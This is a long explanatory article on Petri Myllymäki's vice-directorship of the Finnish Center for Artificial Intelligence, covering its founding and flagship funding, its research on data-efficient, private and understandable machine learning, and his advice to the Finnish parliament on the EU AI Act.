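# Petri Myllymäki's leadership at the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence

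## How the centre was founded and what post Myllymäki held, 2017–2019

The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a joint research centre of Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland. Its researchers develop machine-learning methods and work with companies and public bodies that want to use them. In March 2017 the two universities decided to set up the centre, which opened at the beginning of 2018. Since January 2019 it has been one of Finland's research "flagships", a status that brings long-term funding and that FCAI holds until December 2026.

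Petri Myllymäki, a professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at the University of Helsinki, helped prepare the centre and became its vice-director. Its director was Samuel Kaski, a professor of computer science at Aalto University. The two roles are easy to confuse because Myllymäki also directed an older institute at the time, whose research programmes included the centre.

### Myllymäki before the centre

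Myllymäki took his doctorate in computer science at Helsinki in 1995. According to his one-page *Curriculum Vitae*, his research concerns machine learning and large datasets, in particular Bayesian networks and other probabilistic models. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between them. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on the variables whose arrows point at it, and the product of all the tables gives the probability of any complete set of values. A program can then use observations, such as a patient's symptoms, to calculate how likely each possible cause is.

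He also had long experience in business. His one-page CV lists four companies he co-founded (Ekahau, Cloud'N'Sci, Etsimo and BayesIT), and his later, two-page *Curriculum Vitae* adds Sprint.ai and Sightful. From 2012 to 2016 he was academic coordinator of Data to Intelligence, a national programme of about €40 million in which 50 companies worked with 20 universities and research organisations. In the later CV he describes the past decade, which includes his work for FCAI, as a time of managerial posts after years of leading research projects himself.

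Myllymäki's most important post for the centre was director of the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), a joint institute of Aalto University and the University of Helsinki that dates from 1999. He succeeded Kaski. His later CV gives 2016 as the starting year, but HIIT's *Annual Report 2016* has him beginning a five-year term in August 2015. The earlier date looks right, because Aalto University's *Petri Myllymäki new HIIT director* gives 1 August as his first day and mentions that Kaski had just received a research professorship for 2016–2020, which fits the summer of 2015 best.

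HIIT had a budget of roughly €10 million a year, and its managers had concluded that its basic funding could not sustain a separate department. By the end of 2016 it had given up its own premises and administrative staff. Its researchers worked for departments of Aalto University and the University of Helsinki, with HIIT as a second affiliation, and the institute mainly ran research programmes that involved both universities. A joint centre for artificial intelligence fitted this arrangement well, which is probably why HIIT's director helped prepare it.

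### From the decision to the flagship grant

Preparations took up the rest of 2017. In the *Annual Report 2017* of the University of Helsinki's computer science department, department head Sasu Tarkoma wrote that the department had begun to plan two research centres that year, FCAI and the data science centre HiDATA.

Later in 2017 the University of Helsinki announced the plan. The centre would bring together universities, companies and the public sector to make Finland a leading country in AI research and use. The university quoted Myllymäki at length and introduced him as the director of HIIT, who had taken part in the preparation, but gave him no title in the new centre. It listed four contacts for further information, Myllymäki, Kaski, Arto Klami and Kai Puolamäki, so the preparation was clearly shared. A year later, in the University of Helsinki's *Vuosikertomus 2018*, the department's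 next annual report, Tarkoma credited Myllymäki and Patrik Floréen, a vice-director of HIIT, as the centre's pioneers on the Helsinki side.

The centre held its first large event before it had formally opened. FCAI reported in *Artificial Intelligence Day attracted 600 people fascinated by AI* (2017) that researchers, officials and representatives of more than 180 companies met on 13 December at Aalto's main building in Espoo. Kaski appeared there as "Head of FCAI".

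By then the two universities had applied for flagship status. The Academy of Finland (now the Research Council of Finland), the state's main funder of basic research, had created the Flagship Programme to support clusters of research groups instead of single projects. A flagship has to combine first-rate science with a benefit to the economy or society, and it needs close ties to business and a firm commitment from its host organisations. It runs many projects at once under a common plan. One international panel judges the science of each shortlisted application, and another judges its likely impact. The panels interview the applicants before an Academy subcommittee decides.

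FCAI did not win funding in the Academy of Finland's first call, which drew 15 applications for a total of €168 million against a budget of €25 million. In January 2018 the Academy of Finland (2018) put FCAI on a shortlist of eight, listing Aalto and Helsinki as its only hosts. In April the Academy chose two other clusters, one on materials from renewable sources and one on 6G wireless networks.

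VTT joined as the third founding member in June 2018. FCAI's stated reason was that VTT's industrial contacts and experience with applied technology would help bring the universities' research into companies and public organisations. The Academy's second call closed on 20 June, and FCAI applied with VTT as a member. Neither FCAI nor the Academy said that VTT was added to fix the first application, though the timing fits and a whole panel judged only impact. VTT's industrial contacts would have been useful to the centre with or without a grant.

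FCAI's second attempt succeeded. It was on a shortlist of nine in September, and on 8 January 2019 the Academy of Finland (2019) announced it as one of four new flagships. The two calls together produced six flagships from 30 applications.

FCAI's first grant was €8.3 million for four years from January 2019, with a possible extension of four more. The University of Helsinki put the centre's total budget at around €250 million over eight years in *Significant boost for AI research from the Academy of Finland*. The grant was about 3 per cent of that planned budget, and a second grant of the same size would still have left the flagship share below 7 per cent. The Academy also provided a minority of the funding across the whole programme. For 2019–2022 it contributed €54.5 million to the six flagships, while the host organisations contributed €320 million, almost six times as much.

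The €250 million is therefore best understood as an estimate of all the activity that the founders expected to gather under the centre's name, much of it presumably research they would have paid for anyway. HIIT's figures support this reading. According to HIIT's *Organisation*, the institute's total funding rose from €11.1 million in 2017 to €18.9 million in 2018, and the number of people in the projects it supported more than doubled. But HIIT began to include FCAI and HiDATA in its figures in 2018, when FCAI had no flagship money yet, so a good part of the increase must have come from existing projects that were newly counted. In 2019, the first year of the grant, the total rose by only €1 million, to €19.9 million, of which industry supplied 9 per cent.

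### Who ran what

At the time of the flagship decision, the centre also presented a settled leadership, with Kaski as director and Myllymäki as vice-director. Tua Huomo, an executive vice-president of VTT, was in charge of the network with industry and society.

FCAI also divided the work by subject, according to its website in early 2019. Kaski coordinated fundamental AI research, and Huomo coordinated applied research and proof-of-concept services (short projects that test whether a method works for a particular client). Teemu Roos, a Helsinki professor known for the free online course *Elements of AI*, was responsible for education. Myllymäki's area was "AI across fields", which evidently meant joint work between AI researchers and people from other disciplines, such as medicine. The founders regarded this work as one of the main uses of the flagship money.

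His title during 2018 is harder to establish. After he spoke at a conference on European innovation policy in Brussels that summer, FCAI's *The next AI generation will be the big revolution* called him "FCAI Professor", while HIIT's *Prospects and challenges of AI discussed in a conference on EU innovation strategy* called him "HIIT Director". Neither called him vice-director. The department's annual report for 2018 likewise lists Kaski as head of FCAI and Myllymäki as director of HIIT.

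Two documents suggest that he held the post somewhat earlier than January 2019. The undated one-page CV lists him as vice-director of FCAI and current chair of a Ministry of Education working group on digitalisation and AI, a position that his later CV dates to 2018. The Academy of Finland's instructions for the second flagship call invited "directors and/or vice directors" to answer the reviewers' reports, which suggests that applicants had people in such posts by the summer of 2018. The safest account is that Myllymäki was one of the centre's organisers in 2017, became vice-director sometime in 2018, and appeared publicly under that title from January 2019.

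Myllymäki was second to Kaski within FCAI, but on paper Kaski answered to a group that Myllymäki chaired. FCAI was one of six research programmes at HIIT in both 2017 and 2018, with Kaski as its programme head. HIIT's programme directors sat in a steering group, which Myllymäki chaired as director of the institute. In practice HIIT's role was to coordinate, and the public announcements leave little doubt that Kaski led FCAI. The two had worked in a similar way before, when Kaski headed a national centre of excellence in computational inference and Myllymäki led one of its research groups.

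### Why Finland needed the centre, according to Myllymäki

Myllymäki's case for the centre in the 2017 announcement was mainly practical. He said it should make Finland "a trendsetter in how artificial intelligence research should be supported", and that society should get practical use out of the research as effectively as possible, so that people, companies and authorities would benefit in their daily tasks. On this view, Finland already had good researchers but lacked a quick way to get their results to the people who could apply them.

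The university pointed to start-ups that had grown out of research in the Helsinki area, naming Curious AI and Etsimo, as evidence that such a route could exist. Myllymäki had co-founded Etsimo, so he knew the path from laboratory to company at first hand. This gives his argument some weight, though a couple of start-ups cannot show that a national centre would produce more of them. After the flagship decision, he kept to the same theme when he opened the centre's AI Day in 2019. FCAI's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that new methods were not enough, and that AI researchers had to work with other scientists, companies and public organisations if Finnish industry and society were to get the most from those methods.

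In January 2019 Myllymäki also argued that a cluster like FCAI helps to keep the best minds in the field in Finland and attracts more experts and investment from abroad. He gave no figures. The Helsinki computer science department grew from 17 professors in 2017 to 24 in 2018, with a target of 30. But that growth began before the flagship grant, and much of it depended on a different Academy scheme, which pays universities to strengthen chosen fields. The centre did not create most of those posts, though it may well have made them more attractive to applicants.

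Myllymäki's most ambitious reason was that Europe could still compete in AI. He said that "the game is only just beginning", although many people at the time believed that the United States and China had already won. He argued that existing methods worked well on certain problems but many other applications still had no working solution, and that an early lead on the former did not determine who would solve the rest. He thought Europe's best prospects lay in AI that people can understand and trust and that uses data effectively, and that Finland could set an example for other European countries.

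The argument also assumes that the unsolved applications needed understandable, trustworthy and data-efficient methods, not just larger models and more computing power, and that European groups had an advantage in developing such methods. The second assumption had some local support, since the University of Helsinki had in 2017 named privacy protection, security against hackers and learning from small amounts of data as existing strengths of researchers in the region. But Myllymäki did not explain why American or Chinese groups with far more money would leave those problems to others.

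## The research agenda: AI that needs less data, can be trusted and can be understood

Myllymäki based his hopes for European AI on what he thought existing systems could not do, a view he set out in Brussels on 5 June 2018. According to the conference programme, Science|Business' *Innovative Europe?*, he took part in a 90-minute workshop on how AI would change working life. The other speakers came from the European Commission, the University of Bologna, Rolls-Royce and Business Finland, the state agency that funds innovation.

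He said that current systems worked "remarkably well" in some narrow environments if they had a lot of data. Companies had turned them into convenient tools, which he saw as a main cause of the AI boom at the time. FCAI added in its account of the talk that the data had to be properly annotated, which usually means that people have labelled each example with the right answer. It also described the systems as "black-boxed", so their users had little or no way of knowing how they reached a solution. HIIT reported that he expected the next wave of AI to be more transparent, explain itself and assess uncertainty better.

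This was a fair description of AI in 2018. The need for labelled data has since eased, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. But those models need even more data, and their reasoning is still hard to inspect.

### The slogan and the three objectives

FCAI responded to these limits with the slogan "Real AI for Real People in the Real World", which was still on its front page in August 2026. FCAI's *Our mission* explains each phrase. "Real AI" means systems that come closer to human cognition without trying to copy it. "Real People" are the users, who treat these systems as assistants and also guide them. The "Real World" is where the systems have to work, often with little data and no large labelled datasets.

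FCAI set three scientific objectives: data efficiency, trust and ethics, and understandability. It called them the "bottleneck problems" that kept AI out of many fields.

In *What is artificial intelligence?* (2021), Myllymäki and Arno Solin, a machine-learning researcher at Aalto, gave a plainer account. They wrote of "intelligent-appearing" behaviour because there is no agreed definition of intelligence. They distinguished narrow AI, which handles one problem such as filtering junk mail, from strong or general AI, which could handle all kinds of problems as people do. In their view every current system was narrow, so a breakthrough in one area would not necessarily help in another. General-purpose language models have since weakened that claim, but the goal they gave for FCAI did not depend on it. They wanted powerful but narrow machines to support human intelligence, which is broad but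 limited in other ways. They also defined efficiency more broadly than FCAI's mission page did, including savings in energy and cost as well as data.

### Who led the research

About 70 professors and their groups work on the agenda. FCAI organises the basic research into seven programmes, each with a coordinating professor and a stated link to the objectives.

| Programme | Coordinator | Objectives |
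|---|---|---|
| Agile probabilistic AI | Aki Vehtari, Aalto | All three |
| Simulator-based inference | Jukka Corander, Helsinki | Data efficiency, understandability |
| Next-generation data-efficient deep learning | Arno Solin, Aalto | Data efficiency, understandability |
| Privacy-preserving and secure AI | Antti Honkela, Helsinki | Data efficiency, trust |
| Interactive AI | Antti Oulasvirta, Aalto | Trust, understandability |
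| Autonomous AI | Ville Kyrki, Aalto | All three |
| AI in society | Petri Ylikoski, Helsinki | Trust, understandability |

Myllymäki coordinated none of them. He argued for the agenda in public, and other people's groups developed the methods.

### Data efficiency

A hospital that tries a new treatment may have results for only a handful of patients, and more computing power will not produce more patients. Bayesian learning, the field in which Myllymäki made his own career, compensates by using what people already know. The researcher expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity θ before the new data x arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the distribution after the data:

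p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

Here p(x | θ), the likelihood, is the probability of the data for a given value of θ. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose θ is the share of patients who respond to the treatment, and eight of ten earlier patients responded. A Beta(8,2) distribution can express this. Its density is proportional to θ⁷(1−θ), and its mean is 8/10, or 0.80. Three new patients then take the treatment and one responds, so the likelihood is proportional to θ(1−θ)². Multiplying the prior density by the likelihood gives a result proportional to θ⁸(1−θ)³, which is a Beta(9,4) distribution with a mean of 9/13, or 0.69. The researcher is adding the number of new patients who responded to the first parameter and the number who didn't to the second.

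The new data alone would give an estimate of 0.33. One more response among the three patients would have doubled that to 0.67, while the Bayesian estimate would have risen only from 0.69 to 0.77. The posterior also measures the remaining uncertainty. Here, 95 per cent of the probability lies between 0.43 and 0.90, a wide range that is appropriate for so few patients.

A wrong prior can undo these benefits. Suppose the earlier patients had a milder form of the disease and the true response rate in the new group is only 0.30. After 30 new patients with nine responses, the estimate would still be about 0.43, and after 100 patients with 30 responses it would be 0.35. Enough data will correct the mistake, but the prior has the most influence when data are scarce, so a bad one does the most harm in the cases where researchers need a prior.

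Vehtari's group at Aalto has worked on detecting the problem. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) raise the prior to a power α and measure how far the posterior moves. The prior is weakened when α is below one and strengthened when it is above one. A Beta(a,b) prior becomes Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1). With α = 0.5, the prior in the example becomes Beta(4.5,1.5) and the posterior mean falls from 0.69 to 0.61. With α = 2, the mean rises to 0.76. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the earlier patients.

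The researcher then does the same to the likelihood. If the posterior is sensitive to both changes, the prior and the data probably conflict. The calculation takes little compute because the software reweights existing results instead of fitting the model again. For standard priors such as the Beta, the software package *bayprior* (2026) can check for conflict before anyone fits a model. Neither check can determine whether the problem lies in the prior or the data, and Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop.

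Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood, which for many scientific models nobody can calculate. An epidemiologist may be able to simulate an outbreak without having any formula for the probability of a particular pattern of cases. Simulator-based inference gets around this by comparing simulations with reality. Lintusaari, Vuollekoski and colleagues (2017), in *ELFI*, present open-source software for the purpose. Its simplest method has four steps:

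1. Draw a parameter value, such as an infection rate, from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value.
3. Reduce the simulated and the real data to a few summaries, such as the number of cases per week.
4. Keep the value if the distance between the summaries is below a threshold.

The remaining values approximate the posterior. A strict threshold improves the approximation but discards most of the simulations. Bharti, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-aware simulation-based inference* that current methods often need tens of thousands of runs, which can take days even if each run lasts only a minute.

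One remedy in ELFI is BOLFI, a method that builds a statistical model of how the distance depends on the parameters and uses that model to choose the next run. According to Lintusaari and colleagues, it can speed up inference by up to several orders of magnitude. Bharti and colleagues, who include Kaski, reduce computation in a different way. In one epidemic model, they found that some parameter values take up to ten times as much computation to simulate as others, since faster-spreading disease means more events to calculate. Their method draws the values that need more computation less often and gives each of them more weight. If the penalty is proportional to computation, a value that needs ten times as much is drawn a tenth as often, relative to the prior, and counts ten times as much. The estimate still approaches the right answer as the sample grows, but the uneven weights make it noisier,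 so users have to balance the computation saved against precision.

Simulators let scientists use fewer real observations by doing more computation. They fit FCAI's original idea of data efficiency better than the wider one, which includes saving energy and money. FCAI inherited part of this work, which began before the centre did. ELFI's developers released it in 2017 with support from Kaski's earlier centre of excellence.

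### Trust and the cost of privacy

The objective of trust covers security, fairness and ethical use as well as privacy. Privacy has the most exact definition. A trained model can reveal parts of its training data, which is a serious matter if the data are medical records. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from the result. A training procedure M satisfies it if

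Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outcomes. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Leaving δ aside, ε = 0.1 means that one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 11 per cent. With ε = 8 the limit is a factor of almost 3,000.

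The standard way to train a neural network under this condition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) helped to establish. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates which small change to the model would reduce its errors on them (the gradient), makes that change and repeats the process. DP-SGD selects each example for the batch independently with a fixed probability (Poisson subsampling). It then calculates a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any longer than a fixed length, so no person has a large effect. Finally, it adds random noise to the sum of the gradients to hide the small effects that remain.

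NIST, the US standards agency, notes that adding more of this noise generally improves privacy but makes models less accurate, although simpler models such as decision trees often stay highly accurate. Larger batches and longer training recover some of the lost accuracy in neural networks, but they require more computation.

Honkela's group in Helsinki and a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA measured this extra computation in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024). They further trained two families of image-recognition models, with between 5.7 million and 929 million parameters, on a standard set of labelled pictures. They set ε to 8, a loose privacy guarantee, and counted how many images per second each program could process.

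With Opacus, the most widely used software for private training, vision transformers trained 2.6 to 3.2 times more slowly than without privacy, and ResNets, an older type of network, trained 4 to 8 times more slowly. Most of the delay came from calculating a gradient for each example. These gradients also take up memory, so with a mid-sized transformer, one processor could handle 35 images at a time, compared with 268 in ordinary training. A technique called ghost clipping, which calculates the length of each gradient without storing it, raised the number to 257 and roughly halved the extra training time.

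The researchers also tried up to 80 processors at once. Private training reached 69 per cent of the ideal speed-up and ordinary training 53 per cent. Part of this advantage comes from private training being slower, which puts less strain on the connections between machines. Each test lasted only four training steps, so the study is good evidence about speed but can't show how much privacy reduces accuracy.

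Many faster programs skip Poisson subsampling because it produces batches of varying size, which are awkward to process. This may make their privacy much weaker than their developers claim. *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, the final version of the study, offers a program that samples correctly and runs about as fast as the efficient alternatives. The paper won the best paper award at an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in March 2026, according to FCAI's *Faster AI systems that are also privacy-preserving*. Sebastian Rodriguez, the lead author, told FCAI that the method could be twice as fast as standard libraries like Opacus and that large language models were the next step.

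The result is useful to anyone who trains models on sensitive data. Myllymäki hoped that Europe could take the lead in trustworthy AI, but American companies were also working on this problem. The 2016 paper came largely from Google, and Meta developed Opacus. The Helsinki group's improvement to an already widely used method is valuable, but it does not give Europe the lead.

### Understandability and models of the user

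FCAI wants people and AI systems to understand each other. Myllymäki's complaint about black boxes concerned people's understanding of the systems, which Vehtari's programme addresses with models that can be checked and that include estimates of their uncertainty. Much of Oulasvirta's work is about user models, which describe a person's goals, knowledge and abilities so that a program can predict what the person will do. Oulasvirta has a €2.5 million grant from the European Research Council to study them.

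To infer a person's goal, the program applies Bayes' rule to their behaviour. For example, half the readers of an online medical article might want a quick answer and half might want to check the evidence. If 80 per cent of quick readers and 20 per cent of careful readers skip the methods section, someone who skips it has a 0.8 probability of being a quick reader. If careful readers are often in a hurry and 60 per cent of them skip it, the probability is only 0.57. A program that uses 20 per cent when the true figure is 60 will misclassify many careful readers as quick ones, each with a probability of 0.8.

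Real user models have many more parameters, which simulators can help estimate. In FCAI's *New discoveries with statistical inference*, the researcher Ulpu Remes describes using ELFI to learn the characteristics of individual users from records of how they interacted with a computer. The simulator is a model of a person, and ELFI looks for the parameter values that produce behaviour like that in the records. FCAI's *Simulator-based inference* lists assistants for doctors planning cancer therapy as one possible use.

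Even an accurate record of behaviour can fit several goals. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to walk. Early on the robot mostly falls over, so the person keeps rating standing above lying on the ground. The robot then learns to stand still. The person's answers are all correct, but they are consistent both with wanting the robot to stand and with wanting it to walk.

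The example comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI systems. A person sees two behaviours and picks the better one. The software learns a score R for each behaviour from many such choices, usually assuming that the person prefers A to B with probability e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). A behaviour that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. Teaching a simulated robot to walk forward this way can take more than 700 comparisons.

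Oulasvirta's group, with colleagues in Italy and Sweden, built an interface that shows all the sampled behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. Users can choose whole groups to compare. The software also suggests comparisons for which three versions of its scoring model give different results.

The researchers first tested the idea with simulated users on six tasks, most of them in robotics. Training with the new method produced final scores 69 per cent higher on average than training with pairs, a statistically significant difference. Part of the gain came from having more preferences to learn from, since each comparison of groups yields several. When both methods had the same number of preferences, the advantage was no longer significant. The simulated users also chose their comparisons using the true scores, which real people can only estimate.

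Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning then used both interfaces to train a one-legged robot to hop, giving 21 minutes of feedback through each. They gave 87 per cent more preferences with the new interface and made slightly fewer errors (10.8 against 12.8 per cent). Robots trained with the new interface scored 61 per cent higher on average, but with so few participants this difference was not statistically significant. Users found the new interface more demanding.

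Aalto University's *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* announced a 60 per cent improvement, and FCAI repeated the figure on its front page. Aalto's article mentions the small number of participants, but the evidence from real users doesn't support so firm a figure. There is better evidence that people can give more feedback in the same time. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours at once and doubt that the current design would scale to large language models.

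## What Myllymäki told the Finnish parliament, 2021–2022

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that would ban some uses of AI in the European Union and set conditions for others. It also published an updated plan for coordinating AI investment among the member states. Three committees of the Finnish parliament consulted Myllymäki about these proposals. The Transport and Communications Committee and the Constitutional Law Committee heard him, according to their opinions *Valiokunnan lausunto LiVL 17/2021 vp* (2021) and *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 37/2021 vp* (2021). The Committee for the Future lists a written statement from him in *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 9/2021 vp* (2021).

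Myllymäki's views are clearest in a three-page statement of 14 June 2021, which he signed as vice-director on behalf of FCAI. The statement doesn't name a committee, but he probably wrote it for the Transport and Communications Committee, whose opinion of 23 June deals with the same two proposals.

### Research money and the "CERN model"

The Commission's plan included an "AI lighthouse", a network of leading research centres in different countries. The alternative was a single institution like CERN, Europe's jointly funded particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Myllymäki was glad that the Commission had rejected this "CERN model". He argued that an AI centre depends on its researchers and on the surrounding companies and public bodies, which nobody can move to another country. A network would spread the benefits across Europe, with FCAI as its Finnish member.

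The argument suits research that needs close contact with local hospitals or factories. It is weaker for very large models, which need more computing power than most universities can afford. FCAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it would have a place in a network but not in a single centre elsewhere.

Myllymäki was much less happy with his own government. The Commission had encouraged member states to spend national funds and EU pandemic recovery money on AI research centres. Finland's recovery programme instead paid mainly for AI applications and the platforms that support them. Myllymäki thought Finland would struggle to remain a leading AI country. He found it especially worrying that FCAI had no permanent funding to match AI's potential impact.

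The complaint was accurate, because FCAI was then in the third year of a four-year flagship grant. It was also a request for money that FCAI would receive. The flagship grant covered only a small part of the work done under FCAI's name, so the lack of permanent funding probably threatened the joint centre more than the research.

He also complained that the government had set aside no recovery money for the European digital innovation hubs, which help companies and public bodies adopt new technology. The EU would pay half of the hubs' costs if Finland paid the other half, so each euro of recovery money would have brought in another euro from the EU.

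### The case against defining AI

Myllymäki supported the aim of the AI Act, which was to make Europe a good place to develop AI while keeping people safe and respecting their rights. He objected mainly that the draft did not make clear what it regulated. It listed banned and "high-risk" uses, but the rules applied only to systems that met its definition of AI. A developer could take this as permission to build the same thing with software outside that definition. Myllymäki assumed that the Commission did not intend this and suspected that it resulted from several misunderstandings.

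Myllymäki argued that a system can be harmful without using AI. His example was social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly. Very simple methods are enough for that. A city could give residents two points for each late rent payment and three for each complaint from a neighbour, then refuse housing to anyone with ten points.

Myllymäki also disputed the idea that conventional software is simple. Many computer systems are the result of years or even decades of work, and he pointed out that, like AI systems, they can be unreliable, hard to understand and beyond effective human control. If these faults justify regulating AI, they also justify regulating conventional software.

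He also considered two possible defences of the draft. One was that its definition covered every digital system, which would leave no loophole, but he argued that the Commission was then misleading people by presenting the law as one about AI. The other was that existing laws already dealt well enough with ordinary software in high-risk uses, and he asked why they would not do the same for AI. A reasonable answer is that an inspector can ask to see the rules a programmer wrote, but a system that learned from data may have no such rules.

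The draft's definition relied on an annex that listed branches of AI without defining them, so it left open which systems were covered. Myllymäki thought that no definition of AI, however worded, was fit for legal use, because the field changes quickly and people come to regard methods they once called AI as ordinary software.

He proposed regulating banned and high-risk uses whatever the technology. He expected the law to keep AI in its title, partly for public relations, so he suggested redefining an AI system as any computer system usable for a banned or high-risk purpose. This definition would also cover technologies not yet invented.

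The rest of his criticism concerned vague terms and paperwork. The draft classed some "essential" services as high-risk, and Myllymäki asked whether that included search engines, or social media for people who earn their living on YouTube. He also asked how the Commission had chosen the high-risk areas, since it could later change the list without a new legislative process. The draft provided for "regulatory sandboxes", where developers could try out systems under supervision, but did not specify who would run them or who could take part. He warned that the new procedures could make development slower, riskier and more expensive, which would not attract anyone to Europe. He added that some lobby groups were exaggerating the draft's weaknesses.

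The Transport and Communications Committee reported similar advice nine days later. Experts had told it that the law should focus on uses and be neutral about technology, and that the definition should be general enough to include every technical solution for a given use. The committee had heard 16 experts and did not say which of them had recommended this. The government also wanted the law to be technologically neutral, and Sasu Tarkoma, the Helsinki department head, made much the same case to the Committee for the Future. The idea was popular among Finnish experts, and the committees' papers do not show how much Myllymäki influenced any of them.

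### The proposal and the final law

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires deciding first whether something is an AI system and then whether its use is banned, high-risk or subject to transparency rules. Myllymäki's proposal would have removed the first step.

The final definition has applied since February 2025 and no longer depends on an annex of techniques. It covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. These systems may keep learning after release but do not have to. The most important word is "infer", which, according to *Recital 12*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, refers to machine learning and methods that reason from encoded knowledge. The note excludes systems based solely on rules that people have written to carry out operations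 automatically.

The two definitions lead to different results:

| System | AI under the final Act? | AI under Myllymäki's proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring by rules that officials wrote | No | Yes |
| Social scoring by a model that learned from data | Yes | Yes |
| Spam filter that learned from labelled emails | Yes, but with few or no duties | Probably not |
| Ordinary spreadsheet | No | Yes, on a literal reading |

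The city in the housing example would therefore escape the Act's ban on social scoring. If it replaced its points with a model that learned from past records, the ban could apply, even if the city refused exactly the same people. Data protection and discrimination laws may apply in both cases, but the final Act did not close the gap Myllymäki had found.

He was also right that the boundary would be hard to draw. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) take 12 pages to explain a one-sentence definition, and they are not binding. The Commission leaves out some programs that technically use machine learning, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. It includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules and facts that doctors supplied. It also suggests that many years of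 established use can indicate that a method is only "basic data processing", which is very close to Myllymäki's point that yesterday's AI becomes ordinary software.

His own definition has a different weakness. It would have imposed the paperwork he wanted to reduce on more people, because almost any program could serve a high-risk purpose. An employer can rank job applicants in a spreadsheet, for example. A better definition would have covered systems that someone actually uses, or intends for use, in this way. Even then, many ordinary programs would need the checks and documentation that the Act requires for high-risk AI. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a Commission estimate that certain high-risk systems would each incur €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs. At that rate, a public body with ten rule-based systems in high-risk areas would have to pay around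 €240,000 to €400,000.

General-purpose models are a bigger problem for a law based on uses. Suppose a company sells a language model for any purpose and an employer uses it to rank job applicants. Read literally, Myllymäki's definition makes the model an AI system from the start, along with every other model that could rank applicants. If only intended uses count, the developer can avoid the rules by not stating any. The employer then has to comply without being able to inspect the training data or change how the model works.

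According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and the Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Act regulates by their capabilities rather than by the risks of a particular use. This departs from Myllymäki's principle, though I find it hard to see how a law could deal with such models otherwise. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such chapter either.

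Myllymäki's concern about bureaucracy later gained support in Brussels. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments to help companies comply while keeping the risk-based approach (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendments postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Because of the delay, nobody can yet measure the burden of these rules in practice.

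### The 2022 chapter for the Committee for the Future

In 2021, members of the Committee for the Future, which studies long-term change, put questions to GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI. The committee then asked Finnish researchers for a plain-language survey of AI, which became a book whose title means "AI solutions today and in the future". Myllymäki wrote the introductory chapter with Heikki Ailisto, a research professor at VTT who was responsible for industry and society at FCAI (Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues (2022), in *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa*).

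Ailisto and Myllymäki told the politicians that machine learning could produce only simple programs for narrow, well-defined tasks. Their example was a program that can beat the best professionals at the board game Go but cannot move the stones, see the board or play anything else. The largest neural networks already had hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In their view, adding more would not lead directly to more general AI, and it would make three problems worse:

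- **Opacity.** A network's behaviour results from the tiny effects of millions or billions of parameters, so people can rarely summarise or explain it.
- **Data monopoly.** Larger networks can use more data, which favours the technology giants that have collected it, often at the expense of privacy.
- **Computing and energy.** Training takes more resources as networks grow, and the energy use was already approaching an alarming level worldwide.

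Ailisto and Myllymäki wanted the next generation of AI to need less data, computing and energy, which was also a goal on FCAI's agenda. They also tried to calm fears about general AI. Experts disagreed about when it would arrive, if ever, but the two men thought it very unlikely that a threatening form could arise by accident. They expected AI systems to remain narrow far into the future.

Ailisto and Myllymäki ended the chapter by advising politicians to make time to follow the subject and to push for EU rules that are clear and friendly to innovation. They warned that even the impression of heavy procedures could put companies and public bodies off using AI. They also called for more research funding, closer cooperation between companies and researchers, planned use of AI in public services from health care to defence, more experts from home and abroad, and more training for people already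 in work. They recommended that citizens take the free course *Elements of AI*. Much of this would have benefited FCAI, though it was fairly standard advice at the time.

They were cautious about AI's effect on the economy. In 2017 the consultancy Accenture had predicted that AI would double annual growth in Finland and the United States to 4 per cent, and they noted that nothing like this had happened so far. Their caution still looks sensible. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI in the United States "debatable and not large".

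### Larger networks and general AI

The claim that larger networks would not bring more general AI now looks wrong, and the book contained evidence against it. For the committee's experiment, the futurist Risto Linturi gave GPT-3 two personas by describing them in ordinary language. One was an expert who stressed sustainable development, and the other was an entrepreneur with a passion for technology. They gave very different answers from the same source material. This showed that a single network could take on new roles without retraining, which the Go program could not do.

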